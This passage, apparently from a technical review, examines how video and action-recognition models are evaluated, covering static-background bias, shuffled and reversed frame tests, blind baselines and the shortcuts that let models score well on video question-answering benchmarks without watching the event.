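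Li and colleagues conclude that networks trained with ActorCutMix and FAME had learned to use static cues in the foreground. This makes sense because both methods replace the background, which then no longer predicts the label, while the swimsuit and the helmet still do. The network can therefore reduce its training errors by relying on them more. FAME raised Swin-T's SCUBA score by 7.1 points, but 3.0 of those points came from videos that the network could also label from the repeated frame, so some of its apparent progress on backgrounds was a shift to another shortcut.

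However, the ranking on SCUBA depends on the dataset. With Swin-T on HMDB51, StillMix scored 51.8% and FAME 51.4%. On UCF101, ActorCutMix and StillMix scored almost the same, and FAME scored far lower.

StillMix also has an advantage in the test with two people, because its training videos combine movement with a superimposed still picture, much like a moving person beside a frozen one. ARAS is a fairer comparison because its videos have no such editing. StillMix did best there too, but it beat standard training by only 2.3 points, and the researchers trained each Kinetics version just once.

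A stronger model can improve on SCUBA without relying much more on movement. Li and colleagues tested UniFormerV2, a larger video model initialized with CLIP's pretrained weights. It scored 69.2% on SCUBA, far above Swin-T's 41.7%, but its contrasted accuracy was 27.1%, about one point above Swin-T's. Almost all its extra correct answers were for videos it could also label from a single frame. StillMix raised UniFormerV2's contrasted accuracy to 31.6%, a much smaller improvement than for Swin-T.

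*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) tried to separate static from dynamic information by training two networks side by side. The first received normal video. In one version of the method, the second received either shuffled frames or a single repeated frame, so it had to rely mainly on static cues. Training pushed the first network's features to be statistically independent of the second's. Some versions also penalised the first network if its features revealed the scene.

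On UCF101, the version without the scene penalty raised SHAcc from 19.6% to 25.7% and lowered SBErr from 32.7% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell only from 91.8% to 91.3%. Ordinary accuracy fell more on 32 Kinetics actions that earlier researchers had chosen because people need to see the frames in the right order to recognise them. There, the version with the lowest SBErr reduced it from 36.3% to 27.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.5%.

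These SBErr figures may not be comparable with HAT's, because the paper describes SBErr as a share of the wrong answers rather than of all answers. The HAT measures also can't show whether the network had switched from relying on the background to relying on the person's clothes. That would require a test such as SCUFO or the frozen person.

### Are the test videos to blame?

Cut-and-paste editing can leave rough edges, missing limbs or blurred patches, which might make a network misclassify an action it would otherwise recognise. HAT controls for this by pasting the person into another scene from the same class. SlowFast scored 69.6% on those clips and 18.2% on clips with random scenes, so editing alone can't explain the drop.

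But this control doesn't show that the network can still recognise the pasted person. SlowFast scored 56.1% on clips with the background only, so much of its 69.6% may come from the scene. Li and colleagues checked the person separately by asking online workers whether the moving parts of SCUBA videos showed a named action. They included videos with wrong names to catch people who always answered yes. The workers recognised the correct action in 85.2% of the Kinetics videos, 86.3% of the HMDB51 videos and 96.2% of the UCF101 videos. The movement was therefore still visible in most videos, although confirming a named action is easier than choosing among 400.

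The edited clips may also be unlike anything in the training data. The test is meant to combine actions with unusual scenes, but a striped background is unusual in other ways too. Real footage is the best control for this. Chung and colleagues found that models with a higher SHAcc also tended to score higher on Mimetics, so the edited clips rank models in much the same way as unedited ones. That doesn't show that they measure the size of the effect accurately. Swin-T's accuracy was 32 points lower on SCUBA than on ordinary clips, but only 14 points lower on ARAS. The test sets differ in other ways, but SCUBA probably exaggerates how much a rare scene would harm the network in practice.

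Mime videos, by contrast, can use real footage, but the movement may differ from the real action. Someone miming a deadlift doesn't have to balance a heavy bar, so a network trained on real lifting might reasonably give a different answer. Cho and colleagues control for this by showing the same animated movement against three backgrounds. This means neither the movement nor the animation can explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 31 points higher with a matching background than with a misleading one, though they could explain some of its errors on a blank background. HAT and SCUBA avoid the problem by using people who really performed the action.

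None of these controls shows that a network that names the person's action does so by following the movement. A network can earn the same SHAcc credit by recognising a posture in one frame as by following a movement across several. A tester can separate the two by reordering the frames, which leaves every posture intact.

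## What do shuffled and reversed frames reveal?

Shuffling puts a clip's frames in random order. A system that recognises the action from single frames should do about as well as before, while one that follows the movement should do worse. Reversal plays the clip backwards, so the movement stays smooth and only its direction changes.

How much either test can show depends on the event:

| Event | After shuffling | After reversal |
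|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | A door at several angles, either opening or closing | A door closing |
| Clapping | Hands apart and together, still clapping | Clapping |
| Walking forwards | A person at several points along a path | A person walking backwards |
| Adding milk, then stirring | Both steps, in no clear order | Stirring, then milk rising into the jug |

Reversal is particularly useful for testing recognition of opening and closing because it changes the right answer from one to the other. A system should give the same answer for clapping whether the frames are in their original order, shuffled or reversed, so an unchanged answer is not a failure. Testers therefore need to know which events depend on order before they interpret the scores.

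### Which actions do people need to see in order?

If a network does equally well on shuffled clips, the action may not depend on frame order, or the network may be unable to use that order. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2021) relied on people rather than networks to distinguish between these explanations.

People find shuffled clips difficult because they see false movement between unrelated frames. To prevent this, the researchers showed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, with the other half black. Twenty annotators judged 15 to 30 videos per action from Kinetics and Something-Something. They chose from five to 15 similar actions. For example, the wrong answers for a cooking video were other kinds of cooking.

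An action counted as "temporal" if people recognised it with more than 70% accuracy when the frames were in order and shuffling them reduced accuracy by more than 40 points (for Kinetics) or 60 points (for Something-Something). Adding the actions that people often confused with these gave a set of 50 classes, 32 of them from Kinetics. Shuffling reduced accuracy by 73 points on ski jumping and 47 on sneezing. Accuracy on playing cards fell by 67 points because people mistook it for shuffling cards. But most actions in both datasets didn't qualify, and even in Something-Something, people could recognise many actions without the frame order.

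The researchers then compared networks on these 50 classes and on 50 "static" classes that people could recognise from shuffled frames. I3D had the highest overall accuracy (57.4%), but was only 3.6 points better on the temporal classes than on the static ones. R3D, another three-dimensional network, had slightly lower overall accuracy (56.4%) but a larger gap (5.2 points).

A network that processed each frame separately was 1.1 points more accurate on the temporal classes than on the static ones. It may have found cues in single frames that people don't use, such as a typical camera angle for ski jumps. The human test shows that people need frame order to recognise these actions, but a classifier might still score well without it, which complicates the use of these classes as a test.

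Training affected how much the networks relied on frame order. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy much more for a network trained on temporal classes than for one trained on static classes. This fits the earlier evidence that networks learn the features that help them classify their training data.

### Testing the arrow of time

Video language models can also miss the direction of an event. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found that models often gave the same description to a clip and its reverse, even when the two showed opposite events. They also tested one model, LLaVA-OV-7B, on eight question-answering benchmarks, where shuffling or reversing the frames often reduced its accuracy only slightly or not at all.

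Accuracy can hide a change, because it moves only when the model switches between a right and a wrong answer. Xue and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. If *p* stands for the probabilities with the forward video and *q* for those with the reversed video, their temporal divergence score is

score = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

where the sum runs over the options. Suppose a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% with the forward video, and 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% with the reversed one. It chooses the same answer both times, but the score is 0.13 instead of zero.

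This score comes from three models that had done well on TVBench, a benchmark designed to require temporal understanding, and had lost much of their accuracy when its videos ran backwards. TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass were the most sensitive to direction, while VITATECS, TemporalBench and NExT-QA were less sensitive. However, a question that depends on direction will still get a low score if all three models overlook the direction.

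Xue and colleagues then trained models by rewarding answers that differed between the forward and reversed video. They had to account for static and cyclic clips, where the two answers should be the same.

### Four levels of input

More recent studies give a model the same question with increasing amounts of visual information. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, used a black screen, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and the original video. The "visual dependency gap" for a question is

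gap = (1 if correct with the video, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct with a black screen, otherwise 0)

It is 1 if the model needs the video to answer correctly, −1 if the video makes a correct answer wrong, and 0 if the video makes no difference. The average over all questions is the difference between the two accuracies, which splits into three steps:

average gap = (one frame − black) + (shuffled − one frame) + (original − shuffled)

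These steps measure how much the model gains from a still picture, from varied frames and from the order of those frames. The table shows results for five of Lee's 16 models on 600 Video-MME questions.

| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled | Original | Gain from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 63.0% | 5.8 |
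| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% | −0.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 45.2% | 44.8% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Video-7B gained 18.5 points from seeing a variety of frames but only one point from seeing them in order. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of many benchmarks, similarly found that models keep much of their full-video score when the frame order is disrupted.

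Lee's conclusion that no current architecture uses temporal order at the frame rate tested is too strong, because 7.8 points on 600 questions is about 47 more correct answers. The questions were divided equally among six types, including reading text and recognising objects, and many of them won't depend on order. The models also received only one frame every four seconds, so a movement that lasted a second or two could appear in one frame at most. Lee tried higher frame rates too, but compared the video with a black screen rather than with shuffled frames, so those tests don't show how much order would add.

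In *DementiaCare-Bench*, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the same four levels to label each of 2,023 questions about 94 clips from training videos for dementia caregivers. They gave each question to GPT-4o five times at each level, changing the order of the answer options, and counted the level as sufficient only if all five answers were correct. The question's label was the lowest sufficient level.

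Here is an invented question of the kind they used. A caregiver draws the curtains, turns off the television and reaches for a woman's arm, and the woman shouts. The question is what the caregiver did just before the shout. The options are the three things the caregiver did and one that didn't happen, offering the woman tea.

1. With no frames, all four options are plausible. GPT-4o might favour the arm, but suppose it doesn't choose it every time.
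2. One frame shows the woman shouting and the caregiver beside her, which doesn't settle the question.
3. The shuffled frames show the curtains, the television and the arm. They rule out the tea but don't show which action came last.
4. The ordered frames show the caregiver reaching for the arm just before the shout, and GPT-4o answers correctly all five times.

The question gets the label "temporal". If the caregiver had done none of the things in the wrong options, the shuffled frames would have been enough to answer it, and the label would have been "semantic", which means that a question requires visual evidence but not the frames in order.

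Sheikholeslami and colleagues intended 77.7% of the questions to require ordered frames, but only 34.8% got the temporal label. GPT-4o answered about half of all the questions without any frames. One likely reason is that language models wrote the questions from text records of the clips, and such questions can often be answered from text alone.

Even 34.8% could be too high, because the rule requiring five correct answers can label questions as temporal by chance. Suppose one frame isn't enough to answer a question, and GPT-4o is right 90% of the time with either shuffled or ordered frames. Its chance of getting all five answers right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in each case. It would then fail with shuffled frames and pass with ordered ones on about 24% of such questions (0.41 × 0.59), and these would be labeled temporal even though order made no difference.

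GPT-4o's results suggest that the labels are unstable. It had answered every temporal question correctly five times from ordered frames, yet it scored 61.8% on these questions in the main evaluation. A different number of frames may explain part of the drop. The researchers also discarded questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer even with ordered frames, so they may have excluded some that depend on order.

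### When the score stays the same

A score can stay the same when frames are shuffled or reversed because the question doesn't depend on order, as with clapping, or because the system ignores the order. InternVL2.5-78B is an extreme case, since it scored the same with a black screen as with the original video. However, Lee ran it in a compressed form that may have damaged its visual processing, so the result is weak evidence about the full model.

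A system can also reconstruct the order of frames from their content. If a glass is whole in one frame and in pieces in another, a system can infer that it broke, whichever frame comes first in the input. The same inference doesn't work for a door that is closed in one frame and open in another, because people both open and close doors.

Testers can make reconstruction much harder by joining two unrelated clips, because nothing in the clips suggests which should come first. *ViTAL-X* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test called XTE-Bench, where a system has to choose between the captions "A then B" and "B then A". Another part of XTE-Bench uses forward and reversed clips. Chance is 50% in both parts.

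| | Forward or reversed | A then B, or B then A |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 50.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| ViTAL-X | 68.1% | 70.2% |

The two existing video language models scored close to chance, although people could do both tasks fairly well. Both models are small, and stronger ones may do better. The researchers trained their own encoder, ViTAL-X, on clips edited in similar ways, which gives it an advantage here, but the same training also raised its score on RTime, a separate retrieval benchmark, from 52.5 to 65.3.

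Sethuraman and colleagues also compared each video's numerical representation with that of its reordered version. On a scale where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction, the similarity was above 0.91 in existing encoders and between 0.68 and 0.72 in ViTAL-X. A later part of a system might use a small difference, so a similarity of 0.91 doesn't prove that the order is missing. But an encoder that only averages its frames produces the same representation for both versions.

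Researchers can also ask a model directly whether the frames are out of order. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in sequences from four datasets covering simulated collisions, driving and competitive diving. None of the five open models detected swaps with more than 57.4% accuracy on any dataset, where guessing would give 50%. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on samples of the same sequences, so the frames contained enough information for the task.

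As a control, the researchers replaced one frame with random noise, and the best result rose to 99.6%. The models' failures on swapped frames therefore don't come from a general inability to inspect the sequence or follow the instructions. But a frame of noise is much easier to spot than a swap, and Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge that they didn't match the two tasks for difficulty. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL detected swaps better. A model might also use order to recognise an event but be bad at reporting that two frames were swapped, as Firestone's distinction between performance and competence would suggest.

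### When the score falls

A system may score lower on shuffled videos because it was using the frame order, or because it has rarely processed videos in which people and objects jump between positions. The lower score alone doesn't show that the system was using the order.

One control is to disturb the video but keep the frames in order, for example by holding some frames and skipping others so that the movement becomes jerky. Suppose a system scores 80% on intact clips, 60% on shuffled ones and 72% on jerky ones. Shuffling lowers the score by 20 points. Jerkiness alone lowers it by eight, so about eight of the 20 points probably come from unfamiliar input and the other 12 from the loss of order. This estimate is accurate only to the extent that shuffled and jerky clips are equally unfamiliar to the system.

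Another control compares questions that depend on frame order with questions that don't. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) makes this comparison across the question types in TempCompass. The table shows the average gains for two versions of Qwen3-VL.

| Type of question | Full video instead of one frame | Normal order instead of shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an object's attributes | 52 points | 37 points |
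| Order of events | 21 points | 30 points |
| Direction of movement | 19 points | 12 points |
| Speed | 11 points | 1 point |
| Action | 5 points | 1 point |

The speed questions are the best comparison. The models needed several frames to answer some of them, so confusion caused by shuffling should have lowered their scores, but shuffling lowered them by only one point. Unfamiliar input is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 37-point loss on questions about changes of attribute. For questions about the order of events, the gain from normal order exceeds the gain from the full video because the single frame was the first one, which can reveal which event came first.

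Reversing the frames allows a more precise test when the correct answer for the reversed video is known. For example, a background that changes from pink to blue changes from blue to pink in reverse. A model that follows the frames should then answer "blue to pink", whereas a confused model might give any wrong answer. Rahman therefore scored each answer against both the original and the reversed event.

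Two video language models with similar scores can get frame order from different sources. These models receive each frame with a position code, numbers that indicate its place in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames but left the codes in their original order. Qwen3-VL tended to report the reversed event, at 2.4 times the chance level, while Molmo2 tended to report the original event. When the codes matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 correctly reported the reversed event.

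Molmo2 was therefore using order, but it took that order from the codes. In an ordinary shuffle test, the codes and any time labels must match the new order. Otherwise a model could recover the original order and keep its score.

Models can also be biased towards the forward version of an event. When Rahman showed seven models reversed clips as normal videos, six of them gave the answer for the forward event in 59% to 75% of their errors, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. A model that answers "opening" when a reversed clip shows a door closing may have failed to detect the direction, or its bias may have outweighed what the frames showed.

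A tester can put the altered frames in the answer options and leave the video intact. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), a model watches a clip and chooses the frames that come before or after a named action. The wrong options include the correct frames in reverse and a scrambled selection from the whole clip. Rejecting the reversed option requires recognizing the direction of the event, but a model could reject the scrambled one just because its frames don't form a continuous sequence.

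Shuffling can also leave a score unchanged if the model can answer without the frames. On Rahman's action questions, the models answered about half correctly when every frame was blank, compared with 29% expected by chance.

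## How much of a video question-answering score can be had without watching the event?

A model that receives blank frames, as in Rahman's test, has to answer from the wording of the question and its options, so its score is a blind baseline.

Models can now score higher without the video than earlier models did with it. On EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about three-minute first-person clips, models in the original 2023 evaluation scored below 33% and people about 76%, according to Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent Google model, only the questions and options, and it scored 47.6%. They used a public set of 500 questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large.

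Researchers worried about this before such models existed. In 2022, Buch and colleagues built an "atemporal probe", which picks one frame from a video and answers from that frame alone. According to *Video-Index*, it could answer many of the questions in the benchmarks of the time. The probe may pick the frame that shows the event, so this isn't quite the same as answering without the event. Later audits covered only a few benchmarks each. *Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) counts two for EgoTempo, six for Apollo and nine for Cambrian-S.

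### What the wording gives away

Piercy and colleagues compared Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores with and without the video on six benchmarks. They also tried five simple rules that require no model at all, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The table shows the best of these rules for each benchmark. The last column is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remains without the video:

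share = (score without video − chance) / (score with video − chance)

| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | Without video | With video | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 46% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |
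| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |

Without the video, the model kept an average of 51% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would have achieved much of that. It kept an average of 29% of its advantage over guessing. The video therefore matters a great deal on all six benchmarks, though much less on EgoSchema than on Perception Test.

A model that answers without seeing the video may be using clues in the wording, general knowledge or answers it memorised in training. Piercy and colleagues don't claim that the model had memorised the benchmarks, because they couldn't inspect its training data.

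A scoring rule can also hide a high blind baseline. The released scoring program for Q-Bench-Video scored one blind run at only 17.3%, far below chance. Of the 868 answers, 562 were letters in parentheses, which the program didn't accept. A more tolerant program scored the same answers at 50.8%.

### Five levels of attack

*Video-Index* extends this kind of test to 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound, with about 300 questions from most of them. It calls a system that receives only part of the information an "attacker". A benchmark's exploitability is the largest margin over chance that any of the attackers reaches:

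exploitability = (best attacker's accuracy) − (chance level)

Subtracting both the chance level and the exploitability from a model's score gives the part of the score that lies above the strongest shortcut tested:

remainder = (model's score) − (chance level) − (exploitability)

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark where chance is 25% and the best attacker scores 62%. The exploitability is 62 − 25 = 37 points. The remainder is the model's lead over the best attacker, 70 − 62 = 8 points, which the shortcuts tested don't account for. They could account for the other 37 of the 45 points by which the model beats chance, though the model may not have used them.

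The attackers fall into five levels, each adding information to the one before. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attacker so far comes within five points of a reference model's score. The reference is usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. If the model scoring 70% in the example were the reference, an attacker would need 65% to break the benchmark.

| Level | What the new attackers receive | Benchmarks that break |
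|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options without the question | 17 |
| Text | The question and options | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmark and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | | 38 |

So attackers break 35 benchmarks without any visual information. One is ExAct, which asks models to choose the right expert comment on a person's physical skills. Given only the answer options, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of 300 questions correctly (80%, compared with 20% by chance). In one question about shooting a basketball, the right answer is the only option that says "the participant" instead of "the player" and the only one that gives no reason for its advice.

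TimeScope uses the same question, options and answer for a three-minute video and an hour-long one. A program that copies the answer from the most similar earlier question will get the repeated question right.

A benchmark can also break because the reference model does poorly on it. On LongTimeScope, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19% with 128 frames, while guessing would score about 17%. Guessing comes within five points of the reference score, so the benchmark breaks at the first level even if its options contain no clues to the answer. *Video-Index* notes that breaks at the option level are especially common where the reference model scores close to chance.

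### Did the attackers miss the event?

An attacker that breaks a benchmark at the frame level may still have had information about the event. *Video-Index* compared single frames with captions on 78 benchmarks. One frame came within five points of the reference on only eight of them, and it typically beat the blind model by 3.3 points. The captions came within five points on 23, but they describe 32 separate frames, so they may well mention the event.

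A model can sometimes choose the right answer without evidence of the event. One NExT-QA question asks why a blade stopped moving, and the right answer is that the man stopped it. The captions describe a man in a garden with a drone and, in some later frames, something small on a white platform. They don't mention the baby, lady or girl in three of the wrong options. Claude Opus 5 chose the man, which it could have done by elimination, without evidence that he touched the blade.

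At the order level, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy across 51 benchmarks when the frames were shuffled, but many of those questions may not depend on order. In the other test at this level, models saw only a tenth of the video and kept a median of 78% of their accuracy. This test is closer to withholding the event, although that tenth may still contain it.

These percentages include what a model would get by guessing. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 46.8%, and guessing would score 25%, the model keeps 78% of its accuracy but only 62% of its advantage over guessing. The rest of the video therefore contributes more than one would infer from the 78% alone.

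*Video-Index* also repeated the count using only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark claims to test. Shuffling and shortening the video counted only against the 18 benchmarks that focus on time, and blind models didn't count against those that focus on reasoning and knowledge. The number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 53. All 15 benchmarks that had broken at the order level were outside the group that focuses on time. Of the 18 in that group, six broke on the options alone and ten remained unbroken.

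Survival also depends on the five-point threshold. With all attacks counted again, 45 benchmarks survive at a three-point threshold and 19 at an eight-point threshold. If Claude Opus 5 is the reference model, 48 survive. A stronger attacker could break some of the survivors, so any of these counts may include benchmarks with shortcuts.

Newer benchmarks seem more vulnerable, possibly because more benchmark makers now use language models to write or refine questions and options. Of the 26 benchmarks released by the end of 2024, five (19%) broke before any visual input, compared with 30 of the 89 (34%) released in 2025 and 2026. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about nine points, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for the text and pool levels, where newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks.

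### When three models agree

*Video-Index* evaluates whole benchmarks, whereas Video-Oasis removes individual questions. Lim and colleagues collected 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks and ran six tests, each with three models. In the main version, they flagged a question if all three models answered it correctly on at least one test.

| Test | What the models receive | Accuracy | Questions flagged | Flagged by this test only |
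|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No video | 34–36% | 2,751 | 362 |
| Audio | A transcript of the sound | 46–48% | 1,685 | 301 |
| Narrative | Captions from regular intervals | 43–45% | 6,703 | 1,308 |
| Centre frame | The middle frame | 40–43% | 5,882 | 847 |
| Shuffling | Frames in random order | 51–52% | 8,280 | 1,758 |
| Bag of frames | Frames that match the text best | 31–33% | 4,309 | 1,394 |

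The procedure removed 54% of the questions, leaving 11,332 after people had checked some of the results. Lim and colleagues describe the removed questions as solvable without visual input or temporal context. That doesn't mean they can all be answered without information about the event, because the blind test flagged only 11% of all the questions, while shuffled frames still show the event and captions may describe it.

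The shuffling test needed the most correction. People reviewed the 1,758 questions that only this test had flagged and restored 804 of them (46%) because they judged that these did require temporal information. The 954 questions they did not restore include 410 that they removed as faulty, for example because the annotations were wrong.

Some of the flagged questions must be lucky guesses. The average chance level is 25.63%, so three models that guess independently will all be right on one test with probability

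0.2563³ = 0.017

The probability that this happens on at least one of six tests is

1 − (1 − 0.017)⁶ ≈ 0.10

About 10% of the questions would therefore be flagged even if no model knew anything. Lim and colleagues also report results for looser rules, which require only two models or one model to be right on at least one test. With the loosest rule, a question has 18 chances of being flagged, and guessing alone flags almost everything:

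1 − (1 − 0.2563)¹⁸ ≈ 0.995

| Models that must be right on the same test | Flagged, average of four benchmark groups | Expected from independent guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 55% | 10% |
| At least two | 81% | 66% |
| At least one | 93% | 99.5% |

Lim and colleagues report the last result as 92.7% and suggest that benchmark makers may not have paid enough attention to space and time. But guessing would produce 99.5%, so we can learn very little about the benchmarks from this result. Real models can score lower than guessing here because they often make the same mistakes. The result for all three models is much better evidence, since 55% is far above 10%.

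Even there, shared guesses are a problem. The bag-of-frames test used three versions of CLIP-style encoders, and each answered about 32% of the questions correctly. If they all knew the answers to the same 9% and guessed independently on the rest, each would score 32%, and all three would be right on about 10.5%. All three were actually right on 17.6%. Similar encoders seem to choose the same options even when they don't know the answer, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models. This matters for the 1,394 questions that only this test flagged.

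### What changes when the options are hidden

Multiple-choice options let a model rule out answers and may also indicate what to look for. Piercy and colleagues examined these effects by asking the same questions without options. Two language models judged whether each free-form answer was correct. Separately, another language model, which didn't receive the video, matched each answer to the closest option. The table shows Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy.

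| Benchmark | With options | Without options, by judge | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 54.0% and 63.2% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% and 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 56.0% and 63.8% | 67.7% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 74.7% | 60.3% and 64.2% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 64.5% and 65.6% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 38.0% and 43.6% | 49.3% |

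Only part of the drop comes from the model losing the chance to exploit the options. On EgoSchema, accuracy fell by at least 50 points when the options were hidden, but matching the free-form answers to the options recovered most of the loss. Answers that the judges rejected usually still contained enough information to identify the right option. The size of the drop also depends on how strict the judges are. Piercy and colleagues found that the average gap across their systems ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points, depending on which rating counted as correct.

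They then tested whether options guide the search for evidence, using three agents. An agent here is a model that uses tools to inspect a video over many steps. Suppose it has to find out what the woman in the kitchen did before she took out the milk. If one option is "She wipes the refrigerator", it may search for wiping from the start. Piercy and colleagues prevented this with a method called option-delayed replay:

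1. The agent receives the question without options and searches the video.
2. The researchers save each of its steps and what it found.
3. They restart it from a saved point, either halfway through or at the final step, and show it the options.
4. If they restart it at the final step, it has to choose an option without searching further.

In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, showing the options only at the final step gave scores within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice, where the agent sees them from the start. On LVBench, a proprietary agent called Gaia scored 82.3% with the options from the start, 79.2% with the options only at the end, and 53.3% or 58.7% without options, depending on the judge. Most of the advantage of multiple choice therefore came from having the options when answering, and little from a better search.

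Piercy and colleagues call a search "faithful" when the agent runs it without seeing the answer options, because the options can't influence it. But the agent can still miss the event and answer correctly if, when it makes its final choice, it eliminates options or uses clues in the wording.

Shuffling the answer options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Smaller models may be more sensitive to the order. When *Video-Index* gave Qwen3-VL-8B the options in eight new orders, the model's choice changed on a median of 37% of the questions in a benchmark.

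Errors in the answer key may also make scores misleading. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators check LVBench, a set of 1,549 questions about long videos. The annotators excluded 19 questions as unanswerable and changed the correct answer for 313 of the rest, or 20.5%. Only 94 of these changes moved the key to another of the original options. In the other 219, the annotators rewrote the text of the right option.

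Correcting the answer key hardly changed the gap between scores with and without the video. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 84.1% to 84.9% with the video and from 40.7% to 41.8% without it. Errors in the key therefore don't explain why a model does so well on LVBench without the video.

### Why filtered questions look so hard

One remedy is to remove the questions that attackers can answer through shortcuts. The remaining questions should depend more on the video, but removing the others also changes how models compare.

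Suppose models A and B both answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester removes the 600 that A gets right. A then scores 0% on the remaining 400. B scores 60% if its mistakes are independent of A's, but only 25% if it was trained on similar data and shares 300 of A's 400 mistakes. The two models are equally accurate on the full test, but this selection effect lowers the score of A and of any model that tends to make the same mistakes.

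*Video-Index* ends with a filtered test of this kind, with 840 questions from 76 benchmarks. The researchers first removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the options, the text or one frame. They then removed those that a smaller version, Qwen3-VL-2B, could answer from 32 frames, in order or shuffled. They ranked the rest by how hard they were for the filtering models and used Claude Opus 5 to check the answers to the top 3,000 against the videos. The final set has 210 questions in each of four groups: perception, time, space, and reasoning and knowledge.

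| System | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5% | 1.4% | 8.1 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 14.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 21.3% | 35.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% | 45.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% | 60.6 points |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% | 37.5 points |

Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 1.4% without the video clearly reflects how the questions were selected. Guessing would score 10% even if every question had ten options. The model scored far less because filtering with the same model had already removed the questions it answered correctly without the video, including those it had guessed. Its score with the video also understates its ability, because filtering with a closely related model had removed questions that that model could answer from ordinary video frames.

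The same effect probably lowers the scores of other small open models, which may share some of Qwen's mistakes. *Video-Index* reports that Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 points when given the same kind of input. Some of that gap may come from the filter, and some from Claude's role in checking the answers, since a question was more likely to be kept if Claude could confirm the answer key.

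Selection is a less likely explanation for the result of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it. The wording of the questions can therefore explain only a small part of its score. The model could use tools to find particular moments, enlarge details and inspect many frames. Such tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by 19.8 points on questions it answered both with and without them.

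People can do better than the volunteers' 55.0%. One question is how many price tags a shopper touched after closing a drawer, in a video of about five minutes. The answer is four, and none of the models reported for that question got it right. Answering takes patience and an exact count, so a person may get it wrong even if each touch is easy to recognise.

The filtered version of Video-Oasis raises the same problem. Lim and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 27.5% on the remaining questions and Qwen3-VL-8B about 34%, compared with 25.63% for chance. They conclude that most current models are close to guessing. But the tests used to select those questions included Qwen3-VL and Eagle2.5, another open model, which scored 34.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the filtering tests, scored 46.7%, though it's also a stronger model.

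One experiment suggests that the filter does more than select questions these models find hard. Lim and colleagues knew which part of the video contained the evidence for 2,945 questions. When they gave Eagle2.5 that part, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions the filter had kept, and from 78.0% to 80.8% on those it had removed. The model had fewer errors to correct on the removed questions, so the net reduction in errors is a fairer comparison. It was about 24% for the kept questions and 13% for the removed ones. The kept questions seem to depend more on finding the right moment, but the difference is smaller than the raw gains suggest.

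Astra gained 60.6 points from the video in *Video-Index*, but it may have done so without detecting events. The filter removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from one frame, but Astra, a much stronger model, may have found static cues that Qwen missed.

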